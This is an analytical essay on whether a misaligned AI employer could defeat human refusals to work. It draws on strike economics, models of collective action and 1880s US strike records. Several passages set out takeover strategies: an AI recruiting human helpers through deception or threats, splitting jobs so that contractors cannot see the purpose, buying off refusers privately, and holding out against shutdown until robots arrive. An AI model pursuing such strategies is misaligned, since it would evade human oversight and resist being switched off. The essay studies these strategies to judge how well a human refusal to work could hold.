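# Replacement Labor and AI Employers: Whether Hiring Across Borders Can Defeat a Refusal to Work

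## The claim that local strikes cannot stop an AI employer

A strike is a collective refusal to work that aims to win a concession from an employer, most often better pay. Employers have long answered strikes by hiring replacement workers to do the strikers' jobs while the dispute lasts. Some replacements keep those jobs afterward, which labor lawyers call permanent replacement.

The same contest could arise with an AI as the employer. AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks on their own, can already find, instruct and pay human workers through websites. An agent or group of agents that does this is an AI employer, whatever its legal status. Suppose an AI employer were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its makers and the public did not intend and would oppose, but it still needed people to keep its computers running. Those people could refuse to work,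 which some writers on AI find reassuring. Others answer that the AI would hire replacements elsewhere. Much of the disagreement depends on questions older than AI about what happens when an employer tries to replace people who refuse to work.

### How stopped work becomes leverage

A strike gives workers power because stopped work costs the employer money. Orders go unfilled while rent and interest still fall due. Strikers lose their wages too, so the outcome depends on who can bear losses longer. The employer has reason to settle once it expects a longer stoppage to cost more than the concession.

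The losses can reach well beyond the strikers' own industry. In June 2026, a South Korean union of ready-mix concrete transport workers stopped work, and *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (Chen, 2026) reported disruption at major construction sites for chip factories. A long stoppage threatened production schedules that matter to technology companies around the world. Builders cannot order wet concrete from another continent because it sets within hours.

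Replacement workers reduce the employer's loss from a strike. Suppose a stoppage costs a factory $100,000 a day, net of the wages it no longer pays. Replacements recover 60 percent of that loss, but recruiting, training and guarding them costs an extra $20,000 a day. The factory now loses $60,000 a day, and the strikers have lost two fifths of their leverage. In general, a daily loss of *D* becomes *D*(1 − *r*) + *c*, where *r* is the share of the loss that replacements recover and *c* is their extra daily cost. Hiring them saves the employer money whenever *c* is less than *rD*.

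A strike therefore keeps most of its force when replacements are slow or expensive. But the larger *D* is, the more an employer can sensibly spend on replacements, so employers are most willing to pay to replace the workers whose absence hurts most.

### The argument from dependence

The hopeful view starts from the fact that organizations consist of people who can leave. In *Liberty by Design*, a short book on governing a society that automates its work, Fisher (2025) writes that companies, governments and armies need human workers, and "if they choose to leave an institution, that institution will fail." This restrains the people in charge, Fisher argues, because employees can quit, soldiers can refuse to fire on civilians, and talented people can decline to join projects they think wrong. Fisher treats the choice of whom to work for as a kind of vote that everyone has.

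Fisher is writing about human rulers, and the book warns that automation will take this vote away. The argument also applies to a misaligned AI until automation is complete. An AI system runs on chips in data centers, and people have to run the power plants, make new chips and replace broken servers. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, made this point against predictions of an AI takeover. He argued that few if any robots had the dexterity to repair overhead power lines or replace failing servers, and that nobody can control the world without manpower and infrastructure.

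Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR, has described what an end to this dependence would require. Writing in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, she defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human being suddenly died. It would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and put up the buildings and power sources to run them, with robots doing all the repairs. How far off that is remains in dispute, with Cotra thinking it more likely than not within ten years and Lee giving a median of fifty in Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*

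Until then the AI needs people, but that does not necessarily give them power over it. Cotra herself thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and "maintain robust control while still depending on humans for key physical tasks." Fisher's sentence is true when everyone leaves an institution and no one joins, which is a much larger event than a strike at one power plant or a refusal across one country.

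Machines could replace striking workers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people might gradually lose influence, lists strikes among the ways people deliberately steer the economy, and warns that unions will lose leverage as AI workers become available. The reply to Fisher assumes only that the AI can reach other people, so it does not depend on machines replacing strikers.

### The reply in three steps

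A well-known source for the idea that AIs could gain human helpers is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on the blog Cold Takes by Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The essay imagines a large population of AIs that coordinate against humanity and need somewhere to run safe from shutdown. They could recruit human allies through deception, threats, or sincere promises of better treatment once the AIs were in charge, and some helpers might not know what they were helping with. The allies would rent servers and acquire property, and authorities might struggle to detect the danger because the property would officially belong to humans. AIs could also make purchases themselves, signing agreements digitally and paying by bank transfer or cryptocurrency.

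Karnofsky's essay mostly describes a small number of well-placed helpers, and it does not discuss strikes, wage competition or dividing jobs among many people. Staffing a power grid is a far bigger task than renting a warehouse. A defender of the reply has to add three steps to answer the argument from dependence.

An AI employer can recruit in every country. An employer facing a strike depends on its replacement pool, which is everyone who could do the job and whom the employer can reach. A factory owner in a small town may have a pool of a few hundred. An AI agent can write to applicants in their own languages at any hour, and a marketplace built for agents to hire people reported 539,000 registered workers in over 100 countries within two weeks, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). Registration does not mean that a worker has the training, or is in the right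 place, for a job such as electrical work at a substation. But for work that people can do from anywhere, a local strike would remove only a small fraction of such a pool.

In the second step, an AI employer could offer a premium over the going rate of pay to draw people into work that others refuse. Economists measure the response by the labor supply elasticity, the percentage rise in labor offered when pay rises by one percent. With an elasticity of 2, a 10 percent premium brings in about 20 percent more labor, and with an elasticity of 0.5 it brings in about 5 percent. Karnofsky gives a reason to think the budget could be large. On his assumptions, the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, and each copy might have the skills of a highly paid engineer or trader. That estimate depends on guesses about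 computing costs for a system arriving around 2036. Higher pay also can't produce experienced turbine engineers within days, so the second step is strongest where the needed skills are common or quick to learn.

Rival AI employers would push pay up further. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) examines such a case, in which an AI too powerful for people to punish must still compete with others for what humans produce. This competition helps people who want to sell their labor but does little for those who want the work to stop.

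The third step is task splitting, which divides a job into pieces done by different people, each of whom sees only a part. Each contractor would be easy to replace, because the pieces would be small and simple. Contractors would also have no obvious reason to refuse, since none could see what the pieces added up to. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a study of AI agents and criminal responsibility, observes that a chain from a human user through an agent to hired workers spreads responsibility among them. But someone must check the pieces and fit them together, and some jobs, such as finding a fault in a running turbine, are hard to split.

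Lee responded to Karnofsky's scenario in the comments under his own essay on Understanding AI. He wrote that a workforce large and skilled enough to build a robot army would work out what it was building, and that some of its members would tell the government. He thought small secret workshops scattered around the world, a form of task splitting, could make small arms but none of the heavy equipment that a global war requires. Another commenter pointed out that anyone can earn money from remote jobs and use it to hire people in cities they will never visit.

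Lee's objection is strong for weapons factories but weaker for ordinary upkeep. A technician who replaces a cooling pump in a data center does the same work whoever benefits from it, and has little reason to be suspicious.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives the strongest statement of the reply, a mathematical model in which humans and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Humans receive a share *x* and the AI keeps 1 − *x*. If humans get enough to keep supplying what the AI needs, the AI's output is κ(1 − *x*), where κ is its capability. Otherwise, output falls to a fraction θ of that amount. The fraction θ is 0 if the AI depends on people completely and 1 if it does not need them at all.

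An AI with no concern for people can then either pay them and produce κ(1 − *x*), or keep all the resources and produce κθ without their help. Paying is better only while *x* is below 1 − θ. With θ at 0.4, for example, the AI would give up as much as 60 percent of the resources before it did better alone. Capability cancels out of the comparison, so in this model even an enormously capable AI has reason to pay well if it depends on people, which so far favors Fisher.

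Mohseni then divides the human side into separate groups. If the AI can buy what it needs from any one of several identical groups, each group ends up with only what it would have had with no agreement, however dependent the AI is. When one group asks for a large share, another can offer the same labor for slightly less, and the groups keep undercutting each other until none of them gains from a deal. Dependence gives leverage only to a supplier nobody can undercut. Mohseni gives the example of a coalition that jointly controls the input.

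The proof applies to a real labor dispute only as far as its premises hold. It assumes that the groups of workers are identical, which is a demanding condition, since the crew that runs one chip-making machine may have no equal within a thousand miles. Each group must also be large enough to meet the AI's needs by itself and willing to sell its labor. People who refuse on principle would not undercut one another, but a single willing group that was large and skilled enough would make everyone else's refusal harmless to the AI.

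### A refusal with no deal at the end

Most strikes can be settled with money. *Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks* (Lee Gyu-lee, August 2026) reported that a union on the consumer-device side of Samsung Electronics was demanding extra compensation worth 1,000 company shares per employee. Samsung had earlier awarded some employees bonuses of about US$400,000, and unions in other South Korean industries were also pressing for large profit-sharing bonuses, according to *Samsung's $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (The Straits Times, 2026). The two sides can compromise on demands like these, for example by agreeing on 400 shares instead of 1,000.

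A strike that aims to shut down a misaligned AI leaves no room for compromise, because the workers want the system off and the system cannot pursue its goals if it is off. An employer facing a raise that would cost $5 million has little reason to pay $50 million for replacements, unless it also hopes to discourage the next strike. But an employer facing closure would lose the entire value of its operation by giving in, so it could rationally spend nearly all of that value to avoid closing. A higher offer also does not answer the objection of workers who think the employer is dangerous. Both sides may therefore hold out longer than they would over pay.

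An AI employer can approach refusers one at a time with private offers, and each of them has rent to pay. Unlike a union in a pay dispute, people trying to stop an employer for good cannot promise one another a better contract at the end, only that the employer will stop. They may not need to hold out forever if a government uses the delay to shut the AI down, but the AI may need replacement workers only until it has enough robots.

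People and an AI employer might make a partial deal, in which people keep working and the AI accepts inspection or limits on its growth. Mohseni shows why such a deal might not hold. In a two-period model, people can either halt the AI's progress toward independence and keep their present terms, or let it continue and bargain again later with a stronger party. They halt it whenever they expect the later terms to be worse than the present ones, even if some other later division would have left both sides better off. A binding promise from the AI would solve the problem, but the AI may one day outwit whoever enforces it. The expectation of worse terms later can be enough on its own to turn a dispute over terms into an attempt to stop the AI.

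An employer that gave up on replacement workers in a past wage dispute may have done so because conceding was cheaper, so its decision is weak evidence of what an employer would do with everything at stake.

### What would settle the dispute

Much depends on how many people could replace the strikers, which will vary enormously from job to job. Far more people can label images than repair a high-voltage transformer, and only the repair is place-bound work, which someone must do in person at a particular site. The pay needed to attract replacements also matters. If a modest premium brings in enough people, refusal by a minority costs the AI little. But if pay must rise many times over, even a rich employer may be unable to find enough workers while it still has money to spend.

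Replacements also have to do the job well enough. The strikers may still have real leverage if the new crew can run a plant at only half power, and the strikers may have more leverage than when they began if the crew damages the equipment.

Workers cannot refuse an employer they cannot identify, so one remaining question is whether contractors who do a small piece of a job for an anonymous client ever learn whom the work serves, and whether they quit when they do. Another is whether refusal spreads. Unions have sometimes spread it through sympathy action, in which workers elsewhere decline to handle work or goods for an employer whose own workers are on strike. If the employer can hire in a hundred countries, the refusal would have to spread to every place where it offers jobs.

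## Models of how many people must refuse to work

The number of people who must refuse depends partly on how much the employer will pay to avoid giving in. An employer that sits through a stoppage and then gives in pays for both the lost production and the concession, so it does better to hire replacement workers if they cost less than the two together. If a 40-day stoppage would cost $4 million and the raise that ends it $8 million, replacements are worth hiring at any total cost below $12 million. An employer willing to give in on the first day would lose only the $8 million, so it would spend no more than that on replacements.

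### What the employer weighs

*The Use of Replacement Workers in Union Contract Negotiations* (Cramton and Tracy, 1998) models a firm's choice between enduring an ordinary strike and hiring replacements. The firm compares the wage it would settle for during an ordinary strike with the lower wage it could get once replacements were at work. It hires them if the saving exceeds the fixed cost of recruiting and training them. Suppose the strikers could win $30 an hour, the firm could settle at $26 with replacements in place, and the fixed cost works out at $3 an hour over the life of the contract. The firm would replace the strikers, because it would save $4 an hour in wages and spend only $3. A union that knows these numbers asks for $29 instead, so the firm gains nothing by hiring replacements. The firm hires none, but the threat still lowers the workers' wage by $1 an hour. In this model,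 the firm hires replacements only when the union cannot tell whether the firm's hiring costs are high or low and guesses wrong.

A misaligned AI would lose everything by conceding, so let *V* be everything it expects to gain by continuing. If replacements raise its chance of surviving the refusal from 20 percent to 50 percent, they are worth up to 0.3*V* to it. People who want the AI switched off have nothing like the $29 offer to make, so it would probably hire replacements where a firm and a union would settle.

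Economists have models of disputes in which neither side can accept half. Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas (2020), in *Why Are There Strikes?*, review wars of attrition, in which each side waits for the other to give up and the side with the lower cost of waiting tends to hold out longer. They also give a model of their own in which a firm may want a fight because winning it would finish the union. Each year the two sides spend money preparing for a dispute, and those costs end if the union loses a strike and dissolves. Peace lasts only if

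2*C* ≥ (*e*ᵤ + *e*_f) × δ(1 − λ)/(1 − δ),

where *C* is each side's cost of a strike, *e*ᵤ and *e*_f are the yearly preparation costs of union and firm, λ is the union's chance of winning, and δ is the weight each side gives to next year relative to this one. Say the preparations cost $10 million a year in total and the union has an even chance. If next year counts half as much as this year, a strike breaks out only when its joint cost is below $5 million. If next year counts 90 percent as much, the figure is $45 million. Patience makes the fight more likely, because a patient firm puts more value on being rid of the union for good.

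*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* reaches nearly the opposite result about patience. It predicts that a very powerful AI will be patient, since a digital system can be backed up and has no natural lifespan, and it finds that a patient AI leaves people enough to keep them producing. In the paper's bleakest case, the AI gets only one chance to take what people have made. People then make only what they need to live on, so an AI that wants more must pay them in advance. It pays if the later output, discounted for the wait, is worth at least as much to it as leaving people alone. For example, if trade is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 6, it pays as long as it values output after the wait at 60 percent or more of the same output now.

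The two results differ because Chun and colleagues let one side get rid of the other, while the AI in the second model cannot replace the people it bargains with. The second model also treats humanity as a single player, so it cannot include a minority that keeps working for the AI. The harder question is whether billions of people could act as a single player.

### Why people refuse, and why they might not

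In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave the classic reason to doubt that enough workers will refuse. A raise won by a strike goes to every worker, including those who kept working, but only the strikers lose pay. When some people walk out, labor also becomes scarcer, so the wage offered to anyone still willing to work holds steady or rises. Olson therefore wrote that "all the economic incentives affecting individuals" favor those who ignore the picket line, a passage that *Pitting the Working Class against Itself* (Isaac, McKane and Jacobs, 2022) quotes and disputes. He concluded that large unions survive mainly through compulsion, such as rules that only members may be hired, or through private benefits such as insurance. He expected small groups to do better because each member can see whether the others are doing their part.

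Unfortunately, this argument applies well to a refusal to work for a misaligned AI. If the refusal succeeded, everyone on Earth would benefit, including people who had taken the AI's money, and the AI could pay generously.

Isaac and colleagues reply that workers have overcome these incentives by building norms and organizations. The word "scab" spread as a term of contempt after the American railroad strikes of 1877, and communities shunned the people they called scabs. At the Carnegie steelworks in Homestead, Pennsylvania, in 1892, thousands of strikers and townspeople organized along military lines to look out for strikebreakers. They watched the roads, the railroads and the river, set up warning whistles, and kept scouts in Pittsburgh. Self-interest does not easily explain so much unpaid effort. Homestead shows that workers can build solidarity, but not that solidarity is enough to win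 a strike. Isaac and colleagues name it as a case in which strikebreakers seem to have done serious damage.

The reply also has a mathematical form. In Naylor (1989), in *A Social Custom Model of Collective Action*, people who join a collective action pay a private cost *d* but gain in reputation, and the gain grows with the share *s* of people who have joined. Some care about reputation more than others. If that concern is spread evenly from zero up to a maximum *E*, participation can hold steady only where

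*s*(1 − *s*) = *d*/*E*.

When *d*/*E* is 0.16, the solutions are 20 percent and 80 percent. Once more than 20 percent have joined, others follow until participation reaches 80 percent and stays there, but below 20 percent participation falls to zero. A companion article, *Strikes, Free Riders, and Social Customs*, applies the idea to strikes and finds that support can be stable in the long run.

An employer can upset this balance with a pay premium, which raises the cost of joining, *d*, because refusers give up more money. If *d* rises by half, so that *d*/*E* is 0.24, stable participation drops from 80 percent to 60 percent and the critical mass rises from 20 percent to 40 percent. Above 0.25 the equation has no solution and the action collapses. A slightly better offer can therefore have a very large effect if participation is already close to collapse. The model also depends on people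 knowing who joined, and someone who does an hour of anonymous work on a website at night doesn't risk their reputation with the neighbors.

*Union strikes as coordination games* (Calvete and Griebeler, 2025) uses a penalty instead of reputation. Each worker knows only roughly what share of the workforce must walk out before the employer gives in. A union that wins can punish those who stayed at work, for instance by protecting them less when jobs are cut. If joining costs a worker *g* and the penalty is *p*, the strike can succeed if the required share is no more than 1 − *g*/*p*. With *g* at $2,000 and *p* at $5,000, the limit is 60 percent of the workforce. If the employer's premium doubles *g*, the limit falls to 20 percent. The size of the raise does not appear in the formula because everyone gets the raise whether or not they joined.

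Chun and colleagues sketch a model in which workers who identify with their union get satisfaction from solidarity, and more of it during a strike. Striking can therefore make sense for them even when they expect to earn no more on average than if they had kept working. People who refused to work for a dangerous AI would need a similar motive.

### The share that must refuse

Suppose *N* people can do a job and the employer needs *n* of them. Let *r* now stand for the share of the *N* who refuse. That leaves (1 − *r*)*N* people, and the work stops only if this number is smaller than *n*, which means

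*r* > 1 − *n*/*N*.

If 10 million people could do a job such as labeling images and the employer needs 20,000, a refusal succeeds only if more than 99.8 percent of them take part. If every worker in a country with a tenth of the pool went on strike, nine million people would remain, or 450 for each position. If only 300 people can repair a machine and the employer needs 200 of them, more than a third must refuse, so 101 refusals are enough to stop the work.

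Combining this threshold with the result from Calvete and Griebeler shows how large the penalty for working must be to sustain a refusal. Setting 1 − *g*/*p* equal to 1 − *n*/*N* gives *p* = *gN*/*n*. For the repair crew, the penalty must be at least one and a half times what a worker loses by refusing. For the image labelers, it must be 500 times that loss, and some organization would have to be able to impose it on ten million people in every country where they live. I know of no union that could do that, and the model doesn't show how one might.

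Hiring across borders raises the threshold by increasing *N*. If the AI employer finds another 300 qualified repairers abroad who can travel to the site, the threshold rises from one third to two thirds. Training has the same effect more slowly, and 100 new trainees would raise the threshold from one third to one half. Robots raise it by reducing *n*.

The repair crew also has the advantage that 101 people may all know one another, and Olson's doubts apply least to groups of that size. But a refusal that only just crosses the threshold is fragile. If exactly 101 people refuse, the AI can restart the work by winning back any one of them, and it could afford to pay that person an enormous sum. If 150 refuse, it has to win back 50. The crew might also use its power mainly for its own benefit. In an example Mohseni computes, a small group controls what the AI depends on. Even if the AI cares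 nothing for people, that group stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent, while everyone else has to rely on the AI's goodwill much earlier.

### The pay needed to get around refusers

An employer that has lost part of its labor supply can try to buy it back from the people who are still willing. Suppose the labor on offer at pay *w* is *Aw*ᵉ, where *A* is a constant and *e* is the labor supply elasticity. If a share *r* of people refuse at any price, and refusers are equally common at every pay level, the supply falls to (1 − *r*)*Aw*ᵉ. To get back the amount of labor it had at the old rate *w*₀, the employer must pay

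*w*/*w*₀ = (1 − *r*)^(−1/*e*).

| Share refusing | Pay as a multiple of the old rate, *e* = 2 | Pay as a multiple of the old rate, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 1.41 | 4 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 100 |

A refusal by 2 percent barely changes the cost of hiring in either column. At 90 percent, the cost depends heavily on the elasticity. A workforce of 20,000 people at $50,000 a year costs $1 billion without a refusal, but about $3.2 billion at the higher elasticity and $100 billion at the lower one. The surveys and experiments discussed later address which elasticity is closer to the truth for online workers.

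Private offers would cost less. An AI employer that somehow knew the least each person would accept, and paid exactly that, would spend a third of the $100 billion at an elasticity of 0.5 and two thirds of it at an elasticity of 2.

The formula applies only when the employer was already hiring everyone who would work at the old rate, which is plainly not true of the image labelers. If two million of the ten million would take the job at the going rate and half of them refuse, a million are left for 20,000 positions, and the employer need not raise pay. The formula matters where labor is already scarce, and the threshold also applies there. If 101 of the 300 repairers refuse to work at any wage, the employer cannot hire enough of them, whatever it pays.

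The premium also depends on who refuses. It is small if most refusers would have asked for high pay anyway, and larger than in the table if they are the people who used to work for the least. Many refusers will also work if the pay is high enough, so *r* should fall as pay rises, which would make the figures for 90 percent too high. The figure of 100 deserves little weight because it assumes that one elasticity holds all the way from ordinary pay to a hundred times as much.

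### What task splitting does and does not do

Suppose an AI employer divides a job into *m* pieces and lines up *k* contractors for each. Each contractor refuses with probability *q*, whatever the others do. A piece goes undone only if all *k* refuse, which has probability *q*ᵏ, so the whole job succeeds with probability

(1 − *q*ᵏ)ᵐ.

If a job is split into 100 pieces and each contractor has an even chance of refusing, assigning one contractor per piece gives the employer less than a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of success. Five contractors per piece raise the chance to 4 percent, seven to 46 percent, and ten to 91 percent. Spare contractors therefore help the employer, but splitting the job makes it more likely to fail. With ten contractors available to do the whole job, it would succeed 99.9 percent of the time.

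The employer might still split the job to hide its purpose. If that lowered each contractor's chance of refusing, *q*, from 0.5 to 0.05, assigning two contractors to each piece would give a 78 percent chance of finishing the job, and assigning three would give 99 percent. With only one per piece, the job would still fail more than 99 times in 100, so the employer would need some spare contractors even if it hid the purpose well.

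Spares may also cost the employer little. If contractors refuse openly and at once, the employer can ask them one after another, and at *q* = 0.5 it will ask an average of about two people per piece. It has to hire several at the same time only when the deadline is short or when people accept the work and then fail to deliver it. The number of spares needed also grows slowly with the size of the job. If the job has 1,000 pieces instead of 100, ten contractors per piece give only a 38 percent chance that every piece gets done, but fourteen raise it to 94 percent.

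### Testing the assumptions

All three formulas treat workers as interchangeable, which they usually are not. Cramton and Tracy assume that replacements produce less than the people they replace, and their data on large American strikes in the 1980s are consistent with that. Firms that hired temporary replacements ran at 67 percent of capacity on average, compared with 43 percent for firms that hired none, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. If 200 of the 300 repairers do the job now and the other 100 are out of practice and work at 60 percent of the normal rate, the pool can do the work of 260 experienced people. It then takes 61 refusals among the current crew to stop the work, instead of 101. The same correction would barely change the threshold for labeling images.

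The threshold also treats an operation as either running or stopped. *Why Some Strikes Last Longer* (Crokidakis, 2026) models a university where the administrative staff strike while the professors keep teaching. If teaching counts for 60 percent of the university's activity, that much continues even when every administrator is out. Continued teaching discourages the strikers, but it also puts less pressure on the university to settle. When the discouragement is weak, the second effect is larger. In one example, lasting participation among administrators rises from about 13 percent when no professor works to about 22 percent when all of them do. With stronger discouragement, it falls to about 9 percent. The model's values are illustrative and don't come from an actual strike. The mechanism is still plausible, and it would favor an AI that could get by at 60 percent power while it waited for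 robots, because a long stalemate would give it the time it needed.

An AI may also be unable to spend 0.3*V* on replacements, because it doesn't have the money or because a bank can freeze its accounts. Mohseni counts the harm people can do to an AI when bargaining fails as a second source of leverage, separate from the AI's need for labor. Freezing its accounts would be an example. But the model measures that harm against what the AI can produce, so a loss of fixed size matters less as the AI becomes more capable.

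Checking matters more when a job is split into more pieces. If each of 100 pieces has a 1 percent chance of containing an uncaught fault, the finished job is sound only 37 percent of the time, even if no one refuses to work. An AI can check code or translations itself at little cost. Checking a weld takes a person or a robot at the site, and that inspector is one more worker who can refuse.

The model's most important assumption is that contractors refuse independently. Suppose the ten people lined up for each piece belong to the same trade and decide together. Then *q*ᵏ becomes *q*, because either all ten refuse or none does, and the success rate falls from (1 − *q*ᵏ)ᵐ to (1 − *q*)ᵐ. With *q* at 0.5 and 100 pieces, the rate drops from 91 percent to practically zero, the same as if each piece had one contractor and no spares.

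Far less thorough organization can be enough. If each piece has just a 1 percent chance that everyone able to do it refuses as a bloc, the success rate is [0.99 × (1 − *q*ᵏ)]ᵐ, or about 33 percent, and adding contractors cannot raise it above 37 percent. If one essential trade is certain to refuse, the rate is zero however willing everyone else is. The employer's best answer is to redesign the job so that it no longer needs that trade, or to find people outside the bloc who can do the work, which depends again on the size of *N*.

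Coordinating a refusal also takes effort. Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues (2025), in *Leaders in Social Movements*, ran experiments with garment workers in Myanmar to see what union leaders contribute. J-PAL's *Union Leaders and Factory Workers' Collective Action in Myanmar* gives the sample as 916 workers from 17 unionized factories. Discussion groups that included a randomly assigned leader moved toward agreement on the minimum-wage policy the union preferred. In a second experiment, in which each worker decided separately whether to join a collective effort, Boudreau and colleagues found that leaders raised participation by coordinating people. So organizers can produce the joint decisions that make the splitting formula fail, at least among workers in unionized factories. Contractors hired separately by an AI employer in thirty countries do not know one another's names, and an organizer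 would have to find them before asking them to refuse.

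## Records of American strikes in the 1880s and 1890s

American strikers of the 1880s could often see their replacements arriving, and federal agents counted many of the replacements who stayed. Congress set up a Bureau of Labor in 1884 under Commissioner Carroll D. Wright. In 1886, as unions prepared a wave of strikes for the eight-hour day, the bureau began surveying every strike in the country since the start of 1881, and it published the results in 1888. Federal surveys after the Second World War recorded much less about how each dispute ended.

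### How the agents gathered the records

According to *Essays on Labor History* (Bittarello, 2019), the agents first listed stoppages reported in newspapers and trade journals, then visited every town on the list. They asked employers and workers for their accounts, consulted journalists or other outsiders where necessary, and asked about further strikes in the area. For each strike they recorded its cause and length, wages and staff numbers before and after, each side's losses, and whether a union had ordered it. They also recorded whether the strikers won all, some or none of their demands.

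A later search of local newspapers in Terre Haute, Indiana, found at least twice as many strikes as the bureau had recorded, although the commissioner believed that its agents had found nearly every strike. Bittarello's search of the first half of 1881 found six missing strikes in Chicago, where the bureau had recorded 46, and three in Milwaukee, where it had also recorded three. Short strikes and strikes without a union seem to be missing most often. The bureau also excluded every strike that lasted less than a day. The Commissioner of Labor (1907) noted that these very short strikes were more often complete successes, while strikes without a union failed more often than others. Omitting the very short strikes therefore lowers the measured success rate, while omitting strikes without a union raises it.

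A line in the published tables may describe a strike at one firm, a strike across many firms, or only part of such a strike. The bureau split large strikes when firms settled on different dates or terms, so the 1888 report has 5,407 lines for 3,902 strikes. Isaac and colleagues say they analyze 4,528 strikes in 17 northeastern and midwestern states, but the bureau found only 3,902 in the whole country, so they must be counting lines. A strike that ended differently at ten firms may count ten times, which gives the largest disputes extra weight.

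The Commissioner of Labor counted only stoppages meant "to enforce a demand on the part of employees," so the records would leave out anyone who stopped work to shut an employer down for good.

### Strikes with and without replacements

Workers won at least part of their demands in 53 percent of the strikes that Isaac and colleagues studied. Employers hired replacements in about 40 percent of the strikes, and more than two thirds of those failed, so workers won roughly two thirds of the rest.

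That comparison mixes very different strikes, so Isaac and colleagues estimated how much each feature of a strike raised or lowered its chance of success, holding the others fixed. The features included the year, the industry, the strike's length, the strikers' daily wage as a rough measure of skill, and the employer's losses relative to the strikers'. Strikes in which employers used replacements were still about 33 percentage points less likely to succeed, the largest difference for any feature in the study. Union backing was associated with a chance of success about 14 points higher, and a turnout below half the workforce with one about 11 points lower.

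The fall of 33 points was about as large as the gains from all the measures of solidarity combined. A strike with a union, outside money, full turnout and several firms stopped at once, but with replacements at work, had about the same chance of success as a strike with none of these advantages and no replacements. Leaving replacements aside, more than four in ten strikes in which everyone walked out still failed. But replacements did not make striking pointless, at least in this period, since nearly a third of the strikes with replacements won something, and solidarity helped about as much when the employer hired replacements as when it did not.

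The comparison most relevant to hiring across borders is between replacements from the same town and those from elsewhere. Isaac and colleagues found no significant difference in the damage they did. Outsiders cost the employer about two and a half times as much, but employers hired them anyway. A union's presence reduced the use of local replacements by about 9 percent but had no effect on the use of imported ones. Local people who might take a striker's job had to go on living near the striker, while someone from another city could leave when the dispute ended.

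This fits the argument that an employer with a wide reach can get around local loyalty. The extra cost of outsiders also explains why some employers did not try to hire them. An AI employer hiring people to work online would avoid much of that cost because it would not pay for train tickets or lodging. It would still have to pay the extra cost for on-site work, such as repairs at a power station.

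Pay after these strikes fits less well with Olson's prediction that workers who ignore a picket line will earn at least as much as before. Where employers used replacements, wages ended up about 19 percent lower on average, for old and new workers alike. Employers in the 1880s evidently did not have to offer a lasting pay premium to replace strikers, so the records contain little evidence on how many more people would have come for double the usual wage.

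The strikes that came closest to threatening the employer's position were over union recognition, work rules or sympathy with other strikers. Isaac and colleagues call these control strikes, and they were more likely to fail than strikes over pay alone. Employers seem to have fought harder when strikers challenged their authority. This fits the expectation that an employer facing closure would resist hardest, though a firm that recognized a union in 1885 stayed in business.

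### Why the 33 points may mislead

Employers chose when to hire replacements. If they did so mostly in strikes they already expected to win, such as those where the work was easy to learn and many people nearby wanted jobs, those strikes would have failed more often even without replacements. The daily wage partly reflects these conditions, but the agents could not record how confident an employer felt or how many people were waiting at the gate.

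Employers could instead have saved replacements for the strikes they feared losing, since they had no need to pay for them in a weak strike, when the strikers would soon come back. If so, the true damage was larger than 33 points.

Bittarello's study of the same records shows how much this kind of choice can matter. A simple comparison of strikes with and without a union suggested that unions raised the chance of success by 12 percentage points. But workers with a union behind them may take on stronger employers, which would make the comparison understate the effect of unions. To correct for this, Bittarello used the locations of branches of the Knights of Labor, the largest labor organization of the decade. A nearby branch made union involvement more likely and, Bittarello argues, had no other effect on whether a strike succeeded. On that assumption, unions raised the chance of success by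 31 points and cut the risk that strikers lost their jobs by 22 points, from 56 percent. Isaac and colleagues had no comparable way to correct their figure for replacements, so it could be off by a similar amount in either direction.

The way the bureau recorded replacements may be an even bigger problem. Agents wrote down the number of new employees at the end of a strike, and Bittarello notes that this leaves out temporary strikebreakers. An employer who hired 50 people for a month, then gave in and sent them away, would appear in the tables as having hired no replacements. Whether the agents recorded any replacements therefore depended partly on the strike's outcome.

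This rule can create a large difference in recorded success rates even if replacements have no effect. Suppose employers used replacements in 100 of 200 strikes, and strikers won half the time with or without them. If employers sent the replacements home under the settlements in 25 of the 50 strikes that workers won against them, the agents would record no replacements in those 25. The tables would then list 75 strikes with replacements, of which workers won 25, and 125 without, of which they won 75. The success rates would be 33 and 60 percent, a difference of 27 points. The difference would be smaller if some employers who won also dismissed their replacements, but they had less reason to do so.

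Comparing strikes of the same length and with the same employer losses may hide part of the effect of replacements, because replacements presumably reduce those losses by keeping the plant running.

Replacements probably had some effect, since employers who paid two and a half times as much to bring people from another city must have expected some return. But the 33-point difference in outcomes between strikes with and without replacements is a poor estimate of how many strikers would have won if the employer had been unable to hire anyone.

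### How many came, and from how far

The US Department of Labor published national totals in November 1895, covering both the first survey and a second one that ran to June 1894.

| Period | New employees after strikes | As a share of strikers | Brought from other places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1881–86 | 103,038 | 10% | 36% |
| 1887–June 1894 | 239,431 | 13% | 48% |
| Whole period | 342,469 | 12% | 45% |

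Long-distance recruiting grew quickly, and by the second period almost half of the replacement workers came from outside the place of the strike. Isaac and colleagues, using Rosenbloom's work, put the number of replacements at more than half a million by 1900.

Even so, there was only about one lasting replacement for every eight strikers. Employers usually broke strikes without finding a new person for every job. Many presumably got by with temporary workers whom the agents did not count, or waited until the strikers saw newcomers and decided to return. An employer that can wear down strikers this way needs far fewer replacements than there are strikers. The method only works on people who want their jobs back, and people trying to stop a misaligned AI might not want theirs.

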